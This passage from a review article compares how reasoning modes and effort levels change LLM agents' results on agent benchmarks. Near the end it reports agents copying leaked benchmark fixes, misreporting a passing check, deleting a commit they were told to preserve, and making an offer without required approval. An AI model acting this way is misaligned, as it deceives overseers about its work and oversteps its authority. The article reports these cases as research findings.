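Later work suggests that "fixes" is too strong a word for tasks other than the running sum. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with or without incorrect draft solutions in the context. They told the models to check each draft before solving the problem themselves. Most open models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on the mathematics problems. The table shows the results on 13 of the harder problems from the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts at each.

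| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |

The two Qwen3 models belong to the same family that resisted planted errors in the running sum. The pattern has exceptions, such as Qwen3-8B doing slightly better with wrong drafts on one other set of competition problems. The strongest models lost much less accuracy, but they still lost some. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most benchmarks. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made with a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than attempts made without one.

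The two experiments are compatible. In the running sum, the planted errors were bare numbers that a model could ignore by starting again. Cheng and colleagues planted whole lines of argument about the problem the model was solving and told it to read them. Their drafts came from a few of the strongest open models, so most of the models tested weren't reading their own errors. Still, an agent that retains its reasoning after a wrong diagnosis is more like the models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, although unlike them it can run a test and see the diagnosis fail.

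### Removing the history

If old errors do harm, the simplest remedy is to delete them. Sinha and colleagues tried this with Gemma3 12B, without reasoning, by keeping only the most recent rounds in context. The fewer rounds they kept, the longer the model ran before failing. This works because the latest total already includes the results of all earlier rounds.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took the idea much further, using the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, and the system then discarded the call.

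For every move the system drew answers until one had three more votes than any other, and it threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, giving a 99.9% chance of finishing all million moves without an error. This holds only if the errors are independent. They seem to have been nearly so, since two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves never erred on the same move. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

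So very long execution requires neither a reasoning mode nor any history if the plan is known and the current state fits in a few lines. However, the model did write some text before its answers, and in preliminary tests the reasoning and non-reasoning models used similar numbers of tokens per move.

Ordinary conversation may also need less history than expected. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that response quality often held up when one-sentence summaries replaced all the model's earlier replies. But 36% of the user messages in those conversations made sense on their own, whereas a late step in a long task, such as step 60 of a repair, rarely does.

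An experiment with tool calls gave the opposite result for reasoning traces. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a procedure that turns a message into a short fingerprint. The model knew the procedure and the tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. When its earlier reasoning stayed in the context, it produced the right fingerprint in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on one provider's service. Without that reasoning, it began to loop or stopped early, usually within 12 to 24 calls.

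The size of this effect is uncertain. The count excludes another 71 runs on the same service that never produced a fingerprint, although some were only aborted development runs. Pai and Xian also give no success rate for the stripped version. When they moved the same reasoning, word for word, from the model's special reasoning channel into its visible messages, the model still failed early. The four numbers also appear in the tool calls, which remain in the history either way, so a loss of information can't explain the collapse. The format of the history seems a more likely cause. OpenAI's instructions for gpt-oss are to keep traces while tool calls continue, and a history in any other form may be unfamiliar to the model. According to Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3 learned to reason even when earlier traces are absent.

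### From sums to agents

Real tasks have many possible actions, often several good plans, and mistakes that an agent can undo. The running sum has none of these, and Sinha and colleagues say that progress on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also say that their results apply to current models and might change if models were trained on the task.

The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings, by checking other researchers' annotated records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning was present in about 48% of the failures on the household game ALFWorld, 33% on the simulated shop WebShop and 20% on GAIA, which tests general assistants. This is weak evidence, because they judged the cases by hand and an agent may repeat a failed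 action because it has no better idea. The records also lack the counterfactual history that the running sum allowed, so nobody can tell which failures the earlier errors caused.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison for ALFWorld. In natural runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when it had made no invalid moves, and 6.7% when failed moves and their error messages filled at least 40% of the history. Harder tasks cause more errors and more failures, so the gap overstates the harm from having errors in the history. The researchers therefore stopped attempts partway, inserted failed moves that changed nothing in the game, and let the agent continue with the same number of moves left. For comparison, they inserted harmless text of the same length.

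| Inserted turns | Change in success, failed moves | Change in success, harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 points | −0.9 points |
| 2 | −5.7 points | −3.8 points |
| 3 | −8.2 points | −5.6 points |

These figures are for insertions a quarter of the way through. Insertions halfway through gave a similar pattern, and across all the settings failed moves lowered performance by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than harmless text did. Errors in the history therefore seem to hurt an acting agent, but the effect is small compared with the 33-point gap in natural runs. With three inserted turns, most of the loss came from the extra length. Many more errors might do more damage, as they did in the running sum.

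An agent's mistakes also change things outside its context. If it booked the wrong restaurant, deleting that step from the history doesn't cancel the booking. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that the evidence for self-conditioning came from histories that weren't connected to an environment. They stopped agents at 319 points where the agent had saved a wrong value, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They counted how many of the next few values ended up correct.

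Rewriting the history to show that the agent had saved the right value, while the wrong one was still in place, lowered the score from 50% to 44%. This was probably because the error-free history gave the models no reason to go back and repair the value. When the error was left visible and a note gave the correct value, the score was 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. For an agent that acts on the world, a record of its mistakes can therefore be worth keeping, especially with the correction beside it.

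## Benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off

On most benchmarks, an agent has to both find a plan and carry it out, so running the same model on the same tasks with and without reasoning measures the combined effect on planning and execution. The results vary a good deal between types of task, and some of the variation comes from differences in what researchers switched on.

### Four model pairs on nine benchmarks

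Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, and tried four models at two levels of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 ran either with no reasoning or with a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini ran at low and high effort, so it reasoned in both cases.

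In 21 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and harness, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", since the 21 include ties. The o4-mini comparison also can't show whether reasoning is better than none, and it probably supplied a third of the 36 results, because there were 12 combinations of benchmark and harness.

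Chance could explain why more reasoning scored equal or lower in 21 of the 36 cases. Most of the scores come from a single run, because some of the benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. If reasoning had no effect and an agent solved about half of 50 tasks at either setting, more reasoning would still score equal or lower about 54% of the time, or in 19 or 20 of 36 cases, because ties count against it. If reasoning added 3 percentage points, this would happen about 42% of the time, or in 15 cases. The observed 21 is therefore good evidence against a large benefit on every kind of task, but only weak evidence against a small one. The count also gives a loss of one task the same weight as a gain of ten.

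Many of the failures had causes that reasoning could hardly affect. Kapoor and colleagues analysed logs from three benchmarks and found that in at least 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Reasoning has less room to raise scores on benchmarks where such failures are more common.

The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of keeping earlier reasoning. The OpenAI models ran through an older interface that doesn't pass a model's reasoning back to it on the next call, so o4-mini must have worked without its earlier reasoning. It is unclear whether the Claude models kept theirs.

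### Checking another agent's work

A newer model gained nothing from reasoning on a task that depends heavily on tools. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents judge whether other agents had completed their tasks correctly. The judge could search the web, query the database or open the document that the first agent had worked on. The benchmark contains 516 attempts to judge, and its F1 score combines the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that were right with the share of real successes it recognised.

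DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3 without thinking and 77.1 with it. The paper concludes that the thinking version did worse, but the three runs without thinking had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a gap of 0.2 is too small to support that conclusion. In single domains, thinking raised the score on spreadsheet tasks from 79.7 to 86.5 and lowered it on file-system tasks from 72.6 to 68.8. There were only 38 spreadsheet attempts, so different verdicts on a few of them could account for that gain.

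Access to tools made far more difference than thinking did. Without thinking, the same model scored 64.5 when it judged from the written record alone, nearly 13 points lower than when it had tools. Thinking may have added so little because a judge that can open the spreadsheet has less to infer. It's unclear whether the thinking version kept its earlier reasoning traces between tool calls, as DeepSeek designed this model to do.

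### Planning a route and aiming a camera

In simulated homes, reasoning seems to help with some skills and hurt others. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested models that see through a camera and choose their own movements, down to the distance and angle ("rotate right 15 degrees"). Besides some complex tasks, the benchmark has a separate test for each of four skills:

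- *Perception*: list the objects in view, where they are and what they are resting on.
- *Planning*: put an object where it belongs, using ready-made commands for getting around, so that the main difficulty is choosing the right steps in the right order.
- *Alignment*: turn the camera until the centre of the picture falls on a given object.
- *Navigation*: get within a metre of an object that is visible from the start.

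Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did better at perception and planning but worse at alignment and navigation when they reasoned before each action. The models ran at temperature zero, so they always chose the most likely next token. The history contained earlier actions and images but no earlier reasoning.

Peng and colleagues speculate that long reasoning may add needless complexity and interfere with actions that should be intuitive. They compare this to the division of labour between the cerebrum and the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Their main results don't fit this explanation very well. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before every answer, scored highest of 15 models on both alignment (64%) and navigation (63%). GPT-4o, which doesn't reason unless asked, scored 8% and 50%. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the gap, but long reasoning evidently doesn't prevent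 a model from aiming a camera well.

The theory of serial computation explains part of the pattern. An agent putting a cup in a closed cupboard has to work out several steps that depend on each other, and written reasoning helps with that. Centring a lamp in the picture mainly requires estimating an angle from an image, and more text adds no information about the angle. This would explain why thinking didn't improve alignment, but not why it made alignment worse.

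### Teams in a survival game

The clearest gains from reasoning appear in ALEM, a team game presented in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026). Three agents explore, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters for up to 10,000 steps. Some jobs require two or three agents to act at once, and others require one agent to finish another's work before time runs out. The game scores this coordination separately from ordinary progress, each as a percentage of the highest possible reward.

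The researchers reduced reasoning on the hardest setting for the best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the best closed one, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could switch reasoning off entirely in Gemma but could only choose the lowest level in Gemini.

| Model | Reasoning | Coordination | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 17.5% | 13.8% |
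| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lowest | 9.7% | 10.3% |

The researchers normally ran 20 games per setting for open models and 10 for closed ones. All four scores with less reasoning fall below the 95% confidence interval of the matching score with full reasoning. The researchers also removed the agents' messages and their notes, but reducing reasoning was the only change that lowered both scores for both models.

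None of the agents could reread its earlier reasoning. At every step the harness wrote a new prompt containing the last eight observations and actions, the teammates' messages and a private scratchpad. An agent could keep a plan only by writing it in the scratchpad or sending it to teammates. When Gemini's reasoning contained a plan, its notes or messages also contained one 89% of the time. With reasoning at the lowest level, its average scratchpad entry shrank from 207 characters to 69, and its average message from 132 to 53. So reasoning probably helped Gemini both by improving the current action and by producing notes that improved later ones. Those notes are a form of externalised state, which remains available after the reasoning trace is gone.

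Gemma reacted differently. Without reasoning, its scratchpad entries grew from 153 characters to 228, and the share containing words such as "next" or "will" rose from 37% to 74%. It seems to have moved some of its reasoning into the notes, as Qwen3-8B did its working in the visible answer when thinking was off. If so, the table understates the value of reasoning for Gemma, because Gemma was still doing some reasoning in the "off" condition. Even so, the longer notes didn't make up for the lost reasoning.

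These scores are low even for the best model. In the same setting, a team of three of the researchers reached 22% of the total reward in about 450 steps. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee coordination. GPT-5.4 at high effort ranked second in ordinary progress, at 11.8%, but scored only 4.2% for coordination, less than Gemma without reasoning.

### Customers who hear less

Agents that serve customers have to get information from them and give them enough information to make decisions. In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning interferes with this. They tested seven models on three benchmarks in which another program plays the user: an online shop (115 tasks), an airline (50 tasks) and a phone assistant (224 tasks).

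The researchers added reasoning in two ways, without using the models' own reasoning modes. In the first, the prompt told the agent that it must call a "think" function before every other action and that this had the highest priority. In the second, which follows ReAct, the agent wrote a thought before each action. The table shows success rates without and with the added reasoning.

| Model | Shop, think function | Airline, think function | Shop, written thought | Airline, written thought |
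|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 → 73.2 | 50.0 → 42.0 | 72.2 → 73.9 | 50.0 → 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.0 → 68.1 | 58.0 → 52.0 | 67.0 → 67.8 | 46.9 → 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 → 57.9 | 44.0 → 42.0 | 66.7 → 66.4 | 44.9 → 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 → 37.4 | 58.0 → 20.0 | 64.4 → 64.4 | 60.0 → 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0 → 66.4 | 54.2 → 58.0 | 73.2 → 69.3 | 52.0 → 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0 → 53.9 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 16.5 → 10.4 | 14.0 → 30.0 |
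| Qwen3-30B-A3B | not tested | not tested | 54.4 → 22.6 | 34.0 → 40.0 |

With the think function, 11 of the 12 scores in the table fell. So did all six on the phone benchmark, though four of those fell by less than a point. Written thoughts had no consistent effect, with seven scores rising, five falling and two staying the same. The table doesn't support Li and colleagues' view that both sets of results show a similar trend. With the think function, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 30 points on the shop tasks (the paper's text gives 37, which doesn't match its scores) and 38 on the airline tasks. With written thoughts, it lost no points on either. If thinking itself caused the drops, both methods should have lowered scores, so the compulsory function call is a likelier cause.

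Another problem with the baseline is that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models, so they may well have reasoned before each action anyway. If they did, the comparison for them is between one round of reasoning and two. The added thoughts probably stayed in the history in both versions, since they were ordinary tool calls or text.

The researchers found that agents with added thinking generally wrote shorter replies and told the user less, which is the proposed explanation for the scores. In one conversation, a customer wanted to return several items and cancel an order for a garden hose, but the shop could only cancel the hose along with everything else in that order. The agent without added thinking explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with added thinking only asked the customer to confirm the cancellation, and the customer agreed. The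 restriction never came up in that agent's thoughts. The researchers picked this conversation from those in which only the thinking agent failed, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

To measure disclosure, GPT-4.1 split each reply into single statements and counted those that gave the user information. A person then checked 20 conversations with DeepSeek-V3.1. With thinking on, the number of such statements per conversation fell from 47.8 to 32.5 by GPT-4.1's count and from 47.1 to 37.8 by the human count. The effect is real in this sample, but about 40% smaller by the human count.

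It is less clear whether this is why agents failed. Qwen3-30B-A3B fits the explanation on the shop tasks, where it lost 32 points, and its long replies (150 tokens or more) dropped from 1.42 per task to 0.16. But GPT-4.1's long replies fell by about two-thirds, and its shop score moved by less than a point with either method. Telling agents to disclose as much as possible raised scores by up to 4 points, but the researchers tried this only with agents that had no added thinking, so the result doesn't show that more disclosure undoes the harm from added thinking.

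Reasoning doesn't always make agents less communicative. In the survival game, Gemini's messages to its teammates were more than twice as long with full reasoning as with minimal reasoning. The game's rules explained that some jobs needed several agents at once, so an agent planning its next move had to consider what the others should know. The customer-service prompts put the thinking first and didn't remind the agent to consider what others should know. A sentence in the prompt about what to tell the user might matter more than whether the agent reasons, but nobody has tested that combination.

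### Three sizes of one model

Few studies compare different sizes of the same model. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) compares the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. It uses two household simulators, with 200 tasks in VirtualHome, such as putting several things in the fridge, and 134 in a visual version of ALFWorld, such as washing an object and putting it away.

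In this comparison, each model first explored the house with thinking off, and software turned what it had seen into a list of facts. The model then wrote a complete plan from that list, with thinking on or off. It saw no results while planning and couldn't change the plan afterwards. Since it reasoned only once, there was no earlier reasoning to keep in context or remove.

| Thinking | VirtualHome 4B | VirtualHome 9B | VirtualHome 27B | ALFWorld 4B | ALFWorld 9B | ALFWorld 27B |
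|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 66.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| On, temperature zero | 47.0% | 31.5% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| On, recommended sampling | 39.7% | 31.0% | 57.5% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 18.5% |

The first two rows come from one run each, and the last is an average of three. In VirtualHome, thinking at temperature zero lowered the 4B model's score by 19 points and the 9B model's by 27.5. With 200 tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of at most 5 points from chance, so these drops are real. The 27B model's drop of 2 points could easily be chance. In ALFWorld, thinking at temperature zero helped the three models complete about four, one and two more tasks, respectively. All three failed at least 80% of tasks with or without thinking.

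These results are not enough to conclude that reasoning harms small models and stops harming them somewhere below 27 billion parameters. The 9B model lost more than the 4B model, its three runs with recommended sampling had a standard deviation of 9 points, and the pattern appears in only one of the two simulators.

Temperature zero did not cause the losses. Reasoning models can get stuck in loops when they always choose the most likely token, which is one reason developers recommend some randomness, but the recommended settings gave no better results in VirtualHome. Token limits are harder to rule out. The model could write 512 tokens with thinking off, which is plenty for a short plan, and 32,768 with thinking on, for the reasoning and the plan together. A small model that kept reasoning until it reached the limit would have returned no plan, and the attempt would have counted as a failure,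 so the scores don't show how many failures were missing plans rather than bad ones.

The paper also tested the models with software that prevented them from writing any action the rules of the house didn't allow, such as taking something out of a closed fridge. With thinking off, this raised success in VirtualHome to 84% for the 4B model and to about 99% for the other two. The improvement suggests that most of the failed plans had contained an impossible action. Thinking didn't stop the models from writing such actions. In ALFWorld, the same restriction raised success to only 24–32%, but adding a search that checked where each possible continuation led raised it above 90%. Like the lookahead experiments with FLARE, these results show that an exact model of the environment helps a lot when one is available.

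Albinhassan and colleagues also ran Qwen agents that acted step by step, using camera images and feedback after every action, but only with thinking off. In VirtualHome, they succeeded 5.5%, 10% and 62.5% of the time, from smallest to largest. The smaller agents recovered badly from mistakes. After its first failed action, the 4B agent immediately repeated that action 75% of the time, compared with 8% for the 27B agent. Reasoning might have helped the 4B agent most at that point, but the study didn't test this.

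In ALFWorld, the 27B agent succeeded 26.9% of the time when it acted step by step without thinking. It succeeded 16.9% of the time when it thought at length and then wrote a whole plan, even though it was given the relevant facts. For a model of this size, seeing the result of each action seems to have helped more than thinking beforehand. The 4B model succeeded 1.5% and 5.6% of the time in the same two conditions.

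The other evidence on size is inconclusive. The smaller PaLM models in the original ReAct experiments also did worse with prompted thoughts, but unlike Qwen3.5, they hadn't been trained to reason. In the running-sum test, small Qwen3 models gained a great deal from reasoning. The models in the customer-service study come from different developers, so the effects of size and training can't be separated. We therefore can't name a size above which reasoning starts to help, and the same small model may well do better with reasoning on sums but worse with it on household tasks.

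### Overthinking

The best-known explanation of why reasoning might harm agents comes from *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), which studied agents' attempts to repair software. It defines *overthinking* as relying on long internal reasoning when the agent could interact with its environment. An overthinking agent may keep planning and hardly act, issue several actions at once without waiting for the results, or give up or declare success based on an unchecked prediction. The study used a language model to score 4,018 attempts for overthinking. Attempts with higher scores succeeded less often, and reasoning models had higher overthinking scores than other models.

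This was a useful early warning, but the main result is a correlation. A hard bug makes an agent think longer and also makes it more likely to fail, so longer thinking would be correlated with failure even if it did no harm. Comparing the same tasks with reasoning on and off avoids this problem. In such comparisons, results for later models are mixed. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better with more reasoning in a game that requires constant interaction. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged other agents equally well with and without reasoning. The smaller Qwen3.5 models did much worse with reasoning in VirtualHome, but that can't have been overthinking in this sense, because they had no environment to consult while they planned.

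Training may account for some of the change since early 2025. The first reasoning models learned mainly from problems they could solve without tools, and such training might lead a model to keep reasoning when it should run a test. DeepSeek, MiniMax and other developers have since trained models to reason between tool calls, where checking a result is often the quickest way to earn a reward. None of these benchmarks compares an old and a new model on the same tasks with reasoning on and off, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

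Reasoning leaves less room for interaction only when both count toward the same limit. In *AJ-Bench*, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged more accurately when Shi and colleagues allowed it more rounds of interaction, especially when the original limit was low. If a harness limits total tokens or total time, longer reasoning leaves the agent with fewer rounds. A limit on steps has this effect only if thinking is a separate call that counts as a step, because reasoning in the same model call as the action uses no extra steps. Many agents have no spare steps. For example, the 27B Qwen agent ran out of steps in 45% of its ALFWorld attempts, even without thinking.

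## How much to reason, and at which steps

Most current models offer several levels of reasoning effort, so a user who lets an agent reason still has to decide how much. The best level could be a middle one, or it could vary by task and even by step.

Effort levels don't mean the same thing in every model. According to Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, DeepSeek built the levels of DeepSeek-V4 from specialist models trained with different length penalties. Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, which included tool calls. A higher level therefore tends to produce more reasoning in each step, but it can also produce more steps. This kind of training doesn't guarantee that a higher level does better on any particular task.

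### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Sun and colleagues ran eight models from 2026 at several effort levels on two agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The 44 tasks they used from SWE-Bench Pro require changes to real software projects. Each agent attempted each task once per level, with the same prompts and harness.

Success often rose with effort, but not steadily. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna went from 49% at low effort to 71% at "xhigh", the highest level tested for it. Kimi K3 scored 78% at low, 81% at high and 73% at max. Overall scores also don't show which tasks a model gained or lost. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest level that they had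 solved at their lowest.

Chance could explain these losses. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 of the 89 tasks at either effort level. It would solve about five of them only at the lower level and about five only at the higher one. GPT-5.6-sol's result changed on 13 tasks, eight in one direction and five in the other. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time.

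To check their findings against repeated runs, Sun and colleagues used published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each reasoning level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when moving from high to xhigh. These losses could still be due to chance, because an agent with a one-in-four chance of solving a task at both levels would show such a loss 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that losses occur about as often as chance would predict.

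The DeepSWE data do show a large average benefit. With two attempts per task, the five models' solve rates rose by 9 to 68 percentage points between the lowest and highest reasoning levels compared. The lost tasks are mainly a reason not to trust single runs. The same problem weakens the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's count of cases where more reasoning didn't help.

### Longer trajectories without reasoning

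Switching reasoning off can make an agent take more steps. On the tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 model calls on average without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much, even though it used no reasoning tokens.

The extra cost comes from rereading the history. If the first call contains c tokens and each step adds d more, then n calls read a total of

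n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

tokens. With c = 2,000 and d = 1,000, five calls read 20,000 tokens and twenty calls read 230,000. Four times as many calls can therefore cost far more than four times as much, and GPT-5.6-luna's bill for input rose about twelvefold.

A plausible explanation is that an agent without reasoning finds out by trial and error what it could have worked out beforehand. It runs a command, sees an error and tries another. This always succeeded eventually in these tasks, because the comparison includes only tasks that the model solved at every setting.

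GPT-5.6-sol, however, made more calls when it reasoned more. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, it needed 15 calls without reasoning and 27 at xhigh. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it always solved, its average rose from 14.7 calls at low effort to 28.4 at xhigh. A small amount of reasoning may well produce the shortest trajectories, because it is enough to avoid blind trials but not enough to set off long rounds of checking.

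A little reasoning can also be worse than none. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, solved 26% of problems from the 2026 AIME without reasoning and 78% at low effort. But on Terminal-Bench it scored 43% without reasoning and 31% at low effort, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro fell even more. DeepSeek V4 Flash also gained a lot in mathematics and lost 9 points on Terminal-Bench. This may be because the models reason in their visible messages when reasoning is off, as some Qwen3 models do, while the low setting makes them brief in both their reasoning and their visible messages. The study didn't test this.

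### More checking, and more looking up of answers

High effort changed what the agents did as well as how long they worked. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the behaviour in 30 tasks from each benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more often at the highest effort level labelled than at the lowest, both on tasks they solved at both levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5 as an agent went from 6.6 to 12.3 checks per task on tasks it solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

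Extra checks don't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort level reported that its answer met a numerical limit, but the answer failed the benchmark's own test. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove secrets from a project. At its highest effort level, it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit (a saved version of the code) that it was supposed to preserve.

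The agents also looked for existing solutions. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from problems that programmers have already fixed, and the original test environment contained the projects' full history, including those fixes. GPT-5.6-sol read the commit with the fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. In one xhigh run, it solved the problem itself, then found the official fix, copied it over its own work and confirmed that the files matched. That run cost five times as much as another run that solved the same task without reasoning.

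The researchers then removed the history and blocked most internet access. The table shows each model's success at its lowest level with reasoning and at the highest level tested.

| Model | Original, lowest | Original, highest | Corrected, lowest | Corrected, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% | 84.1% | 47.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% | 72.7% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% | 77.3% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
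| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% | 79.5% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% | 70.5% | 54.5% | 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% | 65.9% | 25.0% | 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% | 93.2% | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 72.7% |

Averaged over the eight models, the correction reduced the gain from effort from 26 points to 8, lowering scores by 2 points at the lowest effort level and 20 at the highest. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit therefore depended on access that the correction removed. Some of that access may have been legitimate, such as reading documentation online, but GPT-5.6-sol's behaviour suggests that the leaked fixes mattered a great deal. With 44 tasks and one run each, the results for individual models are too noisy to show which ones still gain from effort.

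Shortcuts in benchmarks are a serious problem for any comparison of effort levels. A more persistent agent will more often find a shortcut that takes some searching, so its score will rise even if it is no better at the task.

### Where more effort helps

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that effort helps. Each of its 100 tasks is a simulated workday in an office job, with other language models playing the agent's colleagues. The agent has to get the work done without deciding, promising or revealing anything it isn't entitled to. The researchers ran nine models at two effort levels, three times per task.

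Claude Opus 5.5 gained 26.3 points from low effort to max, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 13.5. The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, too little for a clear result in any one of them. But all nine went up. If effort made no difference and the nine results were independent, that would happen about once in 500 times. (They aren't fully independent, because all the models did the same tasks.)

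At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged six reasoning tokens per workday, with none reported in most runs. It still passed 55% of its runs, about the same as Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, which used 41,000 reasoning tokens per run. At max effort, Astra wrote about 9,600 reasoning tokens and passed 68%.

Longer reasoning may not be the cause of these gains. At max effort, Opus 5.5 wrote 57 times as many reasoning tokens per run as at low effort, but it also made 47 model calls instead of 16. It may have done better because it thought harder before each action, or because it read more files and followed up on more messages. Comparing effort levels can't separate these explanations, because the setting changes both. The simulated clock advanced 30 seconds per call however long the model thought, so long reasoning never made the agent late.

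More reasoning effort reduced failures to do something the job required by 30%, but it reduced cases where the agent did something it shouldn't have by only 10%. In one task, a network broadcast displaced a local television show, and the agent needed the sales manager's agreement before offering an advertiser a replacement slot. GPT-6.2 Astra at max effort did the rest of the work but made the offer without approval on two of its three workdays.

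More effort improved Opus 5.5's reliability, raising the share of tasks it solved on all three runs from 7% to 24%. The share it solved on only some runs also rose, from 30% to 47%, as many tasks it had failed on every run were now solved on one or two.

#### Giving up less often

Effort helped even more in *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), and the reason is easier to see. The agent had 28 tools with meaningless names, such as "fn_x9", and had to find out by experiment what each one did. It then used them in five tasks in a row, with a limit of 100 actions per task. In one version of the test, seven of the tools swapped names between tasks.

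With swapped names, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five tasks in 10% of attempts at low effort and 90% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 60% to 100%. Each setting had only 20 attempts, but a difference as large as Gemini's is very unlikely to be chance. In every failed attempt at low effort, Gemini quit before reaching the action limit, while Sonnet 5 kept searching until it ran out of actions.

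An agent could use a pattern in the swapped names to find a missing tool. Suppose the name A used to run a search but now lists files, and the agent remembers that B used to list files. B no longer lists files, so it is the natural name to try next. Following this chain always leads to the missing tool in at most six extra calls, provided the agent had identified every tool beforehand. Sonnet 5 took the next step in the chain about 14% of the time at both low and high effort, compared with 11% for random choice.

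The paper's figures are more favorable to reasoning than its abstract, which concludes that more reasoning only amplifies expensive brute-force search. More reasoning made Sonnet 5's search less wasteful, though it didn't lead the model to a better method. At low effort, the model made 164 calls per attempt to names it had already tried, compared with 132 at high effort. It also used more tokens per solved task at low effort (13,300) than at high effort (11,700), because its failed searches at low effort were so long. Medium effort used the fewest, at 9,700.

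Much of the benefit of higher effort in these two benchmarks seems to come from persistence. Low-effort agents stop too soon or leave parts of a job undone, and higher effort reduces those failures. It helps less when the agent's method is wrong or when the agent should not have acted.

#### Six teammates and 144 data models

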